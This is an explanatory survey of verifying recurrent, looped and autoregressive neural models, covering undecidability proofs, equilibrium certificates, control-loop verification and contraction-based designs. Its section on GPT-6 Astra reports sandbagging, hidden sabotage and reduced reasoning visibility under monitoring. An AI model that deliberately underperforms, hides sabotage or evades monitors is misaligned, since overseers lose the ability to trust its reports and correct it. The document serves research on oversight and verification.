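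The proof can use Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network, which simulates a Turing machine. Once the network has read its program, each update depends only on the state, so a loop can perform all the remaining steps. If the stopping rule ends the loop when the simulated machine halts, the model produces an output on this input exactly when the machine halts. Their network of about 1,000 units can run any program, so whether the model produces an output is undecidable even for one fixed block, if the starting state can vary.

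A ReLU block can perform the necessary operations exactly. In the encoding with base-4 digits 1 and 3, a stack q with 0 on top lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top lies between 3/4 and 1. The following function removes the top symbol in both cases:

4q − 1 − 8 · ReLU(q − 1/2) + 8 · ReLU(q − 3/4)

For a stack with 1 on top and 0 below, q is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The function returns 1/4, the code for a stack that contains only 0.

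This works because no valid stack lies between 1/2 and 3/4. Every ReLU network computes a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, and ReLU networks can compute every such function exactly. With ordinary binary digits, the stacks 0111… and 1000… would lie arbitrarily close together, but removing their top digits would give numbers close to 1 and to 0, and a continuous function can't make that jump. With the base-4 code, the function can fall from 1 to 0 inside the gap.

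The state doesn't have to be large either. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved in 1994 that repeating a piecewise-linear map on two numbers can simulate any Turing machine. One number can store the tape to the left of the reading head and the other the tape to the right, with the machine's control state added as an extra digit. Each combination of control state and visible symbols has its own rectangle in the plane, and within a rectangle one step of the machine is a single linear formula. The rectangles don't touch, so further linear pieces can fill the space between them and make the map continuous. Two hidden layers of ReLU units are enough to compute this map. To simulate a Turing machine with a single number, Koiran and colleagues had to use maps more complicated than those with finitely many linear pieces.

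A transformer block contains such a ReLU network if its attention contributes nothing. The proof doesn't directly cover blocks with normalisation layers, because those layers are not piecewise linear.

The simulation also needs exact arithmetic, because each stack symbol takes two binary digits, so a 64-bit number holds only 32 symbols. In fixed-width arithmetic, a loop on one input has finitely many possible states, so it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever.

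### Memory outside the loop

Zhou and Lu show that a looped transformer can get around the limits of numbers with a fixed number of bits by spreading its memory over many tokens. Their model, which also has a limited loop count, simulates a machine that keeps its memory in queues. In each loop, attention reads the symbol at the front of each queue from a fixed number of tokens back, and a feedforward network applies the machine's transition rule. After L loops, the model writes one token that records the machine's control state and the symbols just added to the queues. The rest of the queues' contents stay in the stored results for earlier tokens. With ten loops per token, a million steps of the machine take 100,000 tokens.

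The same weights work for every input length and loop count. A cap on loops therefore doesn't make verification decidable if both the generated text and the context window can grow without limit. The construction does assume that the model's cache already holds suitable values when generation starts, and Zhou and Lu's bounds don't include the resources needed to fill it.

The cache stores attention results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. In Zhou and Lu's design, a token's third loop reads only what the third loops of earlier tokens stored. The forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that some looped models share cache entries between loops, and that this can make the computation much deeper than the loop count suggests.

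Its example has ten loops per token and room for five cache entries, so the sixth loop overwrites the entry from the first. The next token's first loop then reads a value that has already been through several loops. In this way, each token adds about five loops to the longest chain. Over 1,000 tokens, the chain reaches around 5,000 loops, although no token uses more than ten.

For a fixed number of tokens, the model is still a finite network, but bounds can now loosen along the whole chain. If the number of tokens is unlimited, the shared cache makes the model recurrent over the input as well as over depth, and a proof needs an argument that covers every token.

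### Loops that settle at one point

Some loops are much easier to analyse because they converge. In 2019, Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced deep equilibrium models, whose output comes from a fixed point of the block, meaning a state z with

z = f(z, x)

At this state, another loop changes nothing. A solver can look for it directly instead of running the block many times.

A general block may have no fixed point or many. It has exactly one for each input if it is a contraction, meaning that for some number c below 1, each loop shrinks the distance between any two states under the same input to at most c times what it was. The loop then approaches the fixed point from any starting state. For example, the update v/2 + x is a contraction with c = 1/2, and it settles at v = 2x, since 2x/2 + x = 2x.

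A verifier can enclose the fixed point by finding any closed set that the block maps into itself. If x lies between 1 and 1.2, the interval from 2 to 2.4 is such a set, because one loop turns any v in it into a value between 2/2 + 1 = 2 and 2.4/2 + 1.2 = 2.4. A run that starts in the interval therefore stays there and converges to a point in it. As the fixed point doesn't depend on the starting state, the result also holds for a model that starts at v = 0. An inductive invariant would have to contain the early values of that run, but the interval can leave them out because the proof is only about the fixed point.

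A model that stops early is close to its fixed point but has not reached it. If the block is a contraction with factor c, the remaining distance is at most c/(1 − c) times the last change. For c = 1/2 and the stopping rule from the table, this bound is 0.5. The output for any x between 1 and 1.2 therefore lies between 1.5 and 2.9 after any number of loops, as long as the rule, not a cap on loops, ends the run. One check on a single copy of the block replaces a separate query for every stopping time. If c is 0.99, the remaining distance can be 99 times the last change, and the margin may be too wide to be useful.

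### Certificates for equilibrium models

Contraction alone doesn't guarantee that simple bounds settle. Take a block with two stored numbers:

(a, b) → (0.6(a + b) + x₁, 0.6(a − b) + x₂)

Each loop multiplies the distance between any two states by about 0.85. Interval bounds don't capture this because they treat a + b and a − b as independent. If a and b are each uncertain by r, their intervals after one loop are uncertain by 0.6r + 0.6r = 1.2r. Starting from r = 1 with a known input, the interval bounds allow an error of 38 after 20 loops, while the true error is at most 0.04.

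If each input is also uncertain by ε, an interval enclosure of the fixed point would need r = 1.2r + ε, which no positive r satisfies. With 0.4 instead of 0.6, the equation becomes r = 0.8r + ε, which gives r = 5ε.

Wei and Kolter (2022) used this idea to train equilibrium models that are easy to certify. They treated the interval bounds as a second fixed point and restricted the weights so that this fixed point always exists and is unique. The resulting bounds are the same as interval bounds for an infinitely deep network with shared weights. Their models achieved certified robustness comparable to ordinary networks of similar size. The restriction applies during training, so the method doesn't help with a model whose weights violate it.

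Müller and colleagues (2023) instead built a verifier, Craft, that follows a type of zonotope through the loop. Unlike intervals, zonotopes can represent that two numbers rise and fall together. Once a loop maps a shape into itself, the shape contains the fixed points for all allowed inputs, and further loops can only tighten it. Craft doesn't need to include the states from earlier loops, because only the final state affects the output. Craft was about a hundred times faster than earlier verifiers for these models. But it relies on the models' design to guarantee a unique fixed point, and a trained looped transformer usually has no such guarantee.

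### Do trained looped transformers settle?

Labovich studied which looped transformers can converge to useful answers. Without recall, the input affects only the starting state, and convergence can erase that effect. A loop that halves its state at each step, for example, converges to 0 whatever the input. Labovich proves that for almost all weights, the fixed points of a loop without recall are isolated, so the input can only determine which of them the model reaches.

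With recall, the fixed point can change smoothly with the input. If J and K are the matrices of derivatives of the block with respect to its state and its input, the derivative of the fixed point with respect to the input is (I − J)⁻¹K. For the update v/2 + x, J is 1/2 and K is 1, so the derivative is 2, which matches the fixed point 2x.

Labovich's condition for convergence is that the spectral radius of J at the fixed point is below 1, so small deviations from the fixed point eventually die out. In tests on sudoku puzzles, every state that had converged met this condition. Normalising the state after each loop helped, and removing its effect from the calculation raised the spectral radius substantially. The best models with such normalisation also outperformed the best without it by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess.

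The condition is local, which makes it much weaker than contraction. Consider the ReLU loop

v → v/2 + 2.5 · ReLU(v − 1)

Near the fixed point at 0, each loop halves v. From a start at 1.2, the next values are 1.1, 0.8 and 0.4, and v settles toward 0. From 1.3, they are 1.4, 1.7 and 2.6, and v keeps growing. Measuring J at 0 would not reveal that v grows from some starting points. Labovich acknowledges that the analysis doesn't determine how close to a fixed point a model has to start. The measurements also cover only particular puzzles, whereas a certificate has to bound the derivatives for every allowed input and every state the loop might reach.

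Looped language models may not meet the stronger condition by default. An ordinary transformer layer adds its result to its input, so the old state carries over in full unless the layer subtracts part of it. Labovich found that sudoku models that kept this direct path and had no normalisation after each loop never converged to a fixed point. Standard attention can also stretch distances by an unlimited factor if its inputs are unbounded, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021. Normalisation bounds the states and so makes the factor finite, but the factor can still be well above 1.

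Results from language models are mixed. Huginn still works at 64 loops, which suggests some stability, although Labovich notes that its performance levels off beyond the number of loops used in training. Geiping and colleagues observed that the states of some tokens settle, while those of others keep circling or drifting. A state that keeps circling under a fixed input rules out contraction for that input. According to Fable's literature summary, a 2026 paper by Fu and colleagues found that ordinary looped transformers with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, and that performance became unpredictable beyond the number of loops used in training.

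A developer who wants a convergence proof should probably build the condition into the architecture, as Wei and Kolter did, because training may not produce it.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Looped transformers became publicly controversial in September 2026. Shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that looping helped improve the model's performance but would also make less of its thinking visible.

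Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on X that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He called the reporting confused and said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. If this depth counts the entire computation, his statement rules out a very deep model, but it doesn't give the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four.

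Before Pachocki's statement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the technique "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct how OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Kahn reports that other experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

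Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, objected that Astra might have a "dial" for the number of loops, which OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. A deeper ordinary transformer has no such setting. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, questioned whether a depth limit helps at all. Experts on circuit complexity had told him that such a limit has to be very low to restrict what a model can compute.

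Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to make such claims precise. It measures the longest chain of elementary operations that information can follow without passing through readable text. For a standard transformer, this depth is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. GPT-3, with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and 2,048 tokens, comes to 96 × 84 = 8,064. For a looped transformer, the depth of one loop is multiplied by the number of loops. Redwood Research says that no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and that doubling the depth through looping would equal years of ordinary growth. By this standard, a factor of two is a substantial change, although it is far smaller than what an unrestricted loop would allow.

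The forum post about cache sharing also raises the question of whether Pachocki's figure describes one token or a whole generated text. Its author tested models on long chains of arithmetic that they had to solve without written reasoning. Astra solved chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could. The author then found that Astra could sometimes guess the result without doing every step. On new tasks designed to prevent this, Astra's lead fell to roughly a factor of three. Better training could also explain this lead, and the tests don't show how Astra's cache works. One commenter replied that cache sharing would make OpenAI's public statements close to lies.

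### What OpenAI has said about monitoring

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text, and reports that it violates safety restrictions less often than Sol.

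In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why monitoring has become less reliable: models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and communication, which developers have to supervise; they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning; and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki does not list looping, but it could contribute to the third.

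Outside experts disagree about the loop's role in Astra's shorter reasoning. Raschka thinks the reasoning is shorter because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation of his article. He compares Astra with the GPT-5.6 family, in which Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is less interpretable. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing the number of loops and seeing a comparison with a similar model that has no loop.

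Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) adds that, under the EU's code of practice, developers include such a report in their filings with the European AI Office.

### Unreadable reasoning can still be provable

The dispute over Astra was about whether people can read a model's reasoning, which is a separate question from whether anyone can prove how it behaves. The loop v/2 + x produces no written reasoning, but a one-line proof shows what value it converges to. A large language model that explains every step in plain English is still far too big for any existing verifier, and its explanation may omit something that influenced the answer.

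A limit on depth also has a different effect in each case. If Irving is right, a limit of several hundred layers does little to prevent hidden reasoning. With any fixed limit on loops, even a billion, questions about one pass over a fixed number of tokens have the same decidability as they do for an ordinary transformer. Current verifiers can finish in practice only on networks far smaller than GPT-4 or Astra, so removing Astra's loops would not make it verifiable with these tools.

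The adjustable number of loops that Greenblatt describes matters for proofs as well as for monitoring. A certificate for a model run with four loops does not cover the same weights run with eight. A developer who wants to keep the number adjustable needs either a certificate for every permitted setting or a convergence proof that covers them all.

Readable text helps a human monitor because it exposes intermediate steps, and Redwood Research's measure resets whenever the model writes a token. A verifier can't start over at each token, because a proof has to cover every continuation that some allowed input can produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there can be 50,000 different continuations after each token.

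## Models that read their own output

A transformer with no internal loops still becomes a recurrent system when it generates text, because each new token joins the input of the next pass:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ · F(wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the text after t generated tokens, F(w) is the token the model produces for the text w, and the dot means appending. This is a recurrent update whose state is the text. Unlike the state of a recurrent network, the text grows at every step.

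The model's cache of attention results grows too. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers and uses vectors of 12,288 numbers, each token adds two vectors per layer, or about 2.4 million numbers in total. The text determines all of these numbers, so a proof can treat the text alone as the state, but a verifier that propagates bounds still has to bound the cache.

### How computing power grows with the number of tokens

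Language models often write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys how much these steps add to what a transformer can compute. It compares a single pass to a constant-depth circuit, which combines input bits through gates such as "and", "or", "not" and "majority". The longest path through the circuit's gates does not grow with the length of the input.

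| Tokens generated for an input of length n | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve |
| Proportional to n | Only problems that a Turing machine can solve in about n² steps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |
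| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can solve |

These results allow numerical precision to grow logarithmically with the text's length. Those in the rows for n tokens and polynomially many tokens also replace softmax with attention spread equally over the highest-scoring positions.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of tokens lets transformers solve more problems. For example, a transformer can solve some problems with about n^1.01 tokens that no transformer can solve with a fixed multiple of n tokens. The proof uses two known translations. A transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine with about t tokens, and a Turing machine can imitate t tokens in roughly t² steps, because each token attends to all earlier ones. Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time,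 so these translations show that transformers can solve more problems with somewhat more than t² tokens than with t.

To narrow this gap, Le and colleagues pad the inputs with meaningless symbols. If models could solve no more problems with n^1.01 tokens than with n, padding would extend this equality to higher and higher powers of n, until it contradicted the result for t².

### Recording a machine's tape in tokens

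A Turing machine can overwrite its tape, whereas a transformer can only append text. To simulate the machine, the transformer writes a token for each step, recording the machine's new control state, the symbol it writes and the direction in which its head moves. Suppose the head starts at position 0 and the first three tokens record these actions:

1. Write 1 and move right.
2. Write 0 and move right.
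3. Write 1 and move left.

The fourth step depends on the symbol under the head. The transformer adds up the moves, 1 + 1 − 1, which puts the head at position 1. Attention then finds the most recent step that began at position 1, which was step 2, and reads the symbol 0 from that step's token. If the head has never visited a position, the symbol there comes from the original input.

When a model can write an unlimited number of tokens, verification is undecidable even for a single prompt. The prompt can contain a program for the simulated machine, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether the model will ever write its end token. The undecidability proof for a single encoder pass, by contrast, needs inputs of unlimited length.

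### Agents with external memory

A deployed model stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, however long its text gets. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot simulate every Turing machine, even with an unlimited chain of thought. Its position codes use sines and cosines, which start to repeat once they are rounded, and very small attention weights round to 0. The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers, and any such transformer must get some of them wrong.

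Extra precision does not entirely solve the problem. In a text of n tokens, changing one token other than the last changes the output scores of a transformer with L layers by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n. In a very long text, the right token may therefore score so little above the next-best token that random sampling often picks the wrong one.

An agent program can avoid these limits by storing text outside the model. Qiao and colleagues' design calls a transformer twice in each cycle. Given the expression 2 + 3 × 4, the first call chooses the multiplication and a simple tool fetches 3 × 4. The second call returns 12, and another tool changes the stored expression to 2 + 12. The cycle repeats until only one number remains.

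Qiao and colleagues prove that agents of this kind can simulate any Turing machine, using one cycle per machine step. The transformers have a constant number of layers, and their precision depends only on the machine's program, not on the length of the input. Questions about an agent's whole run are therefore undecidable in general, even though each number in the model has a fixed number of digits. Even a proof that every call correctly follows the machine's rules would not determine whether the machine ever reaches a forbidden state.

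Developers also have practical reasons to build such loops. Qiao and colleagues tested three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. On expressions with 30 operators, the models were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate when run in a loop as agents than when answering in one response. On short expressions the agents sometimes did worse, because an error in any cycle can spoil the result.

### Why a guarantee for one pass does not cover a conversation

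A certificate for one pass covers a particular set of input texts. Suppose a customer-service model has a certificate for every question of up to ten tokens. If a customer asks a ten-token question, the first generated token brings the model's input to eleven tokens, so the certificate doesn't cover the next pass.

To cover a whole conversation, the set would have to include every text that can result when the model adds a token, or the user adds a reply, to a text already in the set. This is the second check for an inductive invariant, applied to texts instead of vectors. For an agent, the set also has to allow for web pages, program outputs and messages from other people. The property may also concern many tokens together. For example, a proof that no single token is offensive does not rule out an offensive sentence.

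Removing the loops inside a model such as Astra would not restore a guarantee, because the model would still form a loop by reading the text it writes. A model with 96 ordinary layers that writes 1,000 tokens can pass information through 96,000 layers in sequence.

### What context limits and random sampling change

Every deployed model has a context window, which limits how many tokens it can process at once. Suppose a model always picks the highest-scoring token and drops the oldest token when the window is full. If its arithmetic gives the same result every time, it must eventually stop or repeat itself forever, because there are only finitely many possible windows. Questions about its output are therefore decidable, but the number of possible windows can be enormous. With 50,000 possible tokens and a window of 2,048, it exceeds 10⁹⁶²³. An agent that saves notes to a file can also bring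 back text that has left the window, so its number of possible states depends on the size of its storage too, which can be far larger than the window.

Most systems sample each token from the probabilities that the model computes. A verifier can treat these random choices as extra inputs and check whether any sequence of choices leads to a forbidden text. With unrestricted sampling, some sequence almost always does, because softmax gives every token a positive probability in exact arithmetic. Top-K sampling chooses only among the K most probable tokens, so it makes some texts impossible. But even with K = 10, a prompt can have 10¹⁰⁰ different continuations of 100 tokens. For many properties, it is therefore more useful to ask how probable a forbidden text is.

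### Control loops that run through the physical world

Control engineers face a similar problem when a feedforward network controls a physical system, which they call the plant. As with the maze controllers, the network has no memory, but the loop through the plant makes the whole system recurrent.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that verification is undecidable even if the plant only returns the network's output as its next input. Their proof uses a ReLU network with six hidden layers that simulates one step of a two-counter machine. The network's three inputs are the current line of the program and the two counters.

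The network contains a part for each line, which must act only when the machine is on that line. For a whole number z, ReLU units can test whether z equals ℓ by computing

ReLU(z − ℓ + 1) − 2 · ReLU(z − ℓ) + ReLU(z − ℓ − 1)

which is 1 if z = ℓ and 0 otherwise. The parts for all other lines leave the counters and the line number unchanged. Repeating the network runs the whole program, so no algorithm can always determine whether the system reaches a given state. Schilling and Zimmermann also prove undecidability for networks with a single wide hidden layer, because the loop can do the work of the missing layers.

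### The 2026 competition for neural network controllers

In practice, verifiers can handle many small control loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted 12 benchmarks. The systems have 2 to 12 state variables, the properties cover 0.4 to 40 seconds, and no controller has more than 1,000 neurons. To prove a property, the tools start with a box of possible initial states and over-approximate the set of states the system can reach from it.

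| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved the property, in 0.1–3.2 s |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 6 s | 30 | CROWN-Reach needed 135 s and CORA 412 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Three tools found a violation |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | CORA needed 33 s and CROWN-Reach 58 minutes |
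| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | CORA succeeded only for a smaller initial box |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | No tool settled the query |

Verification depends heavily on the size of the initial box. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after narrowing the initial ranges by a factor of 100. For the pole, CORA reduced each range to 40% of its original width, leaving less than 3% of the box's volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make this benchmark difficult, because each step can add to the over-approximation.

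In the docking benchmark, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulations looked safe, but CORA's over-approximation grew too large to prove safety. The immrax results are for slightly different systems, because immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

### Recurrent controllers and exact reachable sets

The controllers in the competition are feedforward. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies loops in which both the controller and the model of the plant are recurrent ReLU networks. It represents the reachable states as hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope extends an ordinary zonotope with variables that can only be −1 or 1, so it can represent the different linear cases of a ReLU network exactly.

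Every ReLU unit that could be either on or off adds one of these two-valued variables. To limit the computation, Zhang and Xu can describe a chosen number of these units exactly and replace the ReLU graph of each remaining unit with a triangle that contains it. If a unit's weighted sum lies between l < 0 and u > 0, this triangle has area −lu/2. The method keeps the units with the largest triangles exact, since simplifying them would probably lose the most precision.

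The main example is a system of two carts with four state variables. One network, with four memory units, models the carts, and another, with eight, controls them. Over five time steps, only nine ReLU units could be either on or off, so there were at most 2⁹ = 512 cases. The method can also work backwards from an unsafe region to find every initial state that leads there. However, the result applies to the network that models the carts, so a guarantee for real carts would also need a bound on how much the model differs from them.

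These control problems are tractable because they have few state variables, known equations and short horizons. A language model's context can contain thousands of tokens, no equation describes how a user or website will respond, and an agent may run for many thousands of steps.

### Bounds on the probability of a harmful response

Researchers can prove weaker guarantees about full language models by fixing one prompt and a maximum response length. They also need an oracle, a program that labels each response harmful or harmless. They then try to bound the probability that the model gives a harmful response.

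*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If a search finds two different harmful responses with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the total probability of harm must be at least 0.003, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

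To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues run the model on sample responses and compute the average difference between its internal vectors for harmful responses and for harmless ones. The search favours probable branches whose vectors point in the harmful direction. If this direction is misleading, the search may find few harmful branches, but the lower bound is still correct.

They tested this on prompts asking for the ingredients of an explosive. The oracle labelled a response harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. Each method could generate about 1,000 tokens in total, with up to 128 per response. The table gives one result for each of two models, both with top-10 sampling. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely.

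| Model | Temperature | Proven lower bound | Upper bound from sampling, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9% |

Ordinary sampling found no harmful response in either case. The new method proved that harmful responses are possible, but the bounds are too far apart to show how likely such responses are. The upper bounds are also only statistical. If all n samples are harmless, the upper bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), so 12 samples give the 26.4% in the table. An upper bound below one in a million would take about 3.7 million samples, all harmless.

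A search can also prove upper bounds on the probability of harm if it tracks harmless responses. Suppose it has found complete harmless responses with a total probability of 85% and harmful ones totaling 3%. The remaining 12% is undecided, so the probability of harm lies between 3% and 15%. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *BEAVER*. Their verifier always continues with the most probable undecided branch. They prove that no method can settle every branch above a chosen probability with fewer passes through the model.

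Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for private information, insecure code and toxic language. They call a prompt risky if the probability of a violation exceeds a chosen threshold. Compared with a sampling-based verifier, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky, with fewer passes. The researchers also sampled from a distribution of adversarial contexts that wrap a request in different instructions. For every model and task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts in this distribution were risky.

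Proving that a prompt is safe is usually harder, because the search has to account for nearly all of the probability. If a model gives each token in a 100-token response a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of only 0.0027%. Even 10,000 such responses would cover 27% of the total.

Both methods give sound bounds for the prompts they analyse, relative to the oracle's definition of harmful output. A list of forbidden words, for example, may flag a harmless warning and miss dangerous instructions that use other words. The bounds also do not apply to other prompts or to later turns in a conversation.

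### Enforcing a rule while the model runs

A run-time check enforces a stated rule at each step, whatever the network computes. One form is constrained generation, in which a program blocks every token that would break the rule. Suppose a model has to write an expression with balanced brackets within a fixed number of tokens. The program never lets the number of tokens left fall below the number of open brackets. With five tokens left and four open brackets, it blocks another opening bracket, because the remaining four tokens could not close five brackets. It still allows a letter, which leaves exactly enough tokens to close the four open brackets.

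This condition is an inductive invariant, and its proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds for a model of any size. But it guarantees only that the brackets balance, and the expression may still be wrong or useless.

The program that runs an agent can check each action before carrying it out, but the check may need its own memory. If an agent has a total budget of $100, a rule that allows every payment of up to $20 doesn't enforce the budget, because six $20 payments would total $120. The program has to store the amount already spent and allow a payment only if the new total is at most $100. If every payment goes through this check, the agent will stay within its budget for any number of steps, though it may still buy the wrong things.

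Blocking an action is not always safe in a physical system. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can slow down by 8 metres per second every second needs about 56 metres to stop, so a check that first intervenes 10 metres before an obstacle is too late. The check must keep the car in states from which it can still stop in time, which requires a reliable model of the car and its surroundings.

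Run-time checks also protect only the systems that keep them. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads a model with public weights can remove the filters around it.

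## Designing recurrent models that can be verified

A run-time check can enforce a rule even when nobody can verify the network. Developers can also make the network itself easier to verify by limiting its number of steps or the size of its state, keeping its update simple, or choosing a design in which old errors always fade. Each choice means giving up some capability, speed or memory.

### Fewer steps and smaller states

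A hard cap on loops makes each pass over a fixed number of tokens a finite computation, as in the systems Melo and colleagues propose, which are built to halt. But the model can't use more loops than the cap allows, even when an input is harder.

A developer can limit recurrence over the input in a similar way, for example by resetting the state to its starting value after every 100 tokens. Every stretch between resets then begins in the same state, so a proof about each output in the first 100 steps holds for texts of any length. But the model loses all information from before the last reset.

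A low-bit state makes it possible to check every combination of state and token. A 20-bit state has about a million values, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 52 billion combinations, which a computer could check in under a minute at a billion per second. At 40 bits, the same search would take about 1.7 years. Such small states hold very little, since it takes 16 bits just to record which of 50,000 tokens came last. Models that use them are also harder to train, because a small change to a weight usually leaves the rounded state unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero.

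### How contraction limits the effect of an input change

Contraction allows a much larger state. Suppose each step multiplies old differences by at most q, with q below 1, and changing an input by ε moves the next state by at most ε. If every input changes by up to ε, the states differ by at most ε after one step, ε + qε after two, and never more than

ε(1 + q + q² + …) = ε/(1 − q)

For q = 0.5 the limit is 2ε, and for q = 0.99 it is 100ε. Both limits hold for inputs of any length. The same sum covers rounding errors.

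Murray's certifier relied on a Lipschitz constant, or bound on the gain, which limits how much a change in the input can change the output. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how networks with such limits built in provide robustness certificates in one forward pass.

In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, Thapliyal (2026) tested the idea on a linear state-space classifier for toxic comments. A penalty during training pushed the update matrix's largest row sum of absolute values below 1, which makes the update a contraction. The share of correctly classified comments that had a certificate rose from 41% to 59%.

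Thapliyal also states that certification is impossible for long inputs when the row sum is 1 or more, which is wrong. The update

(a, b) → (0.5a + 10b + x₁, 0.5b + x₂)

has a row sum of 10.5. If each input is uncertain by δ, interval bounds still limit the uncertainty in b to 2δ and in a to 42δ, however long the input is.

### Building the limit into the parameters

A training penalty encourages contraction but does not guarantee it, whereas some designs guarantee it for every parameter setting. If the model stores a single number, the developer can let training choose any θ and multiply the stored number by tanh(θ), which always lies between −1 and 1. For matrices, developers usually start from a product XᵀX, which has no negative eigenvalues for any X, and compute the weights from it so that they satisfy the inequality that proves contraction.

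*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) applies this method to models that combine a linear update with a nonlinear layer. In the general design, the layer's output feeds back into the layer, so each step has to solve for a fixed point, as in deep equilibrium models. The developer can also set a limit on the gain. The table shows results for models that predict vibrations in an F-16 fighter jet and have about 118,000 parameters.

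| Guaranteed limit on the gain | Largest gain that a search found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None prescribed | 91.0 | 16.2% |

All five models are contracting, so contraction alone did not greatly reduce accuracy here. The tight limits on the gain raised the error substantially, and the tightest nearly doubled it. An ordinary recurrent network of similar size was about ten times as sensitive as these models typically were.

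This kind of gain limit measures the change in a whole sequence as the square root of the sum of squared changes. If each of 10,000 inputs changes by 0.01, the total input change is 1. With a gain limit of 10, the total output change is at most 10, but all of it could occur in a single output. The limit for one output therefore grows with the length of the input, whereas the limit from contraction does not. A developer who wants a guarantee for inputs of unlimited length needs contraction as well.

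Solving for a fixed point at every step is slow. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces the layer that requires this with an ordinary feedforward network that never enlarges the distance between two inputs. The linear part around it shrinks distances, so any difference that travels around the loop dies out. The resulting models ran 14.5 to 45.7 times faster than equilibrium networks with similar numbers of parameters. They were slightly less accurate on two tasks and better on another.

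State-space models allow similar guarantees. In *L2RU*, Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025) offer two versions of the linear update, both with a guaranteed limit on the gain. The first uses a full matrix and can represent almost every linear system within the limit when the state, input and output have the same size, but it has to process the sequence one step at a time. The second uses a diagonal matrix, which allows many steps to be processed in parallel but excludes some systems that meet the limit. When the researchers trained both versions to imitate a system with a gain of 3, the full version reached that gain once the limit was set slightly above 3. The diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even with much higher limits, and its predictions were worse.

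Stacking layers can also restrict the model more than necessary, because L2RU's overall limit is the product of a separate factor for each layer. If each factor is 2, ten layers give a limit of 1,024, and the model has to scale its output down accordingly, even if the layers never reach their worst cases together.

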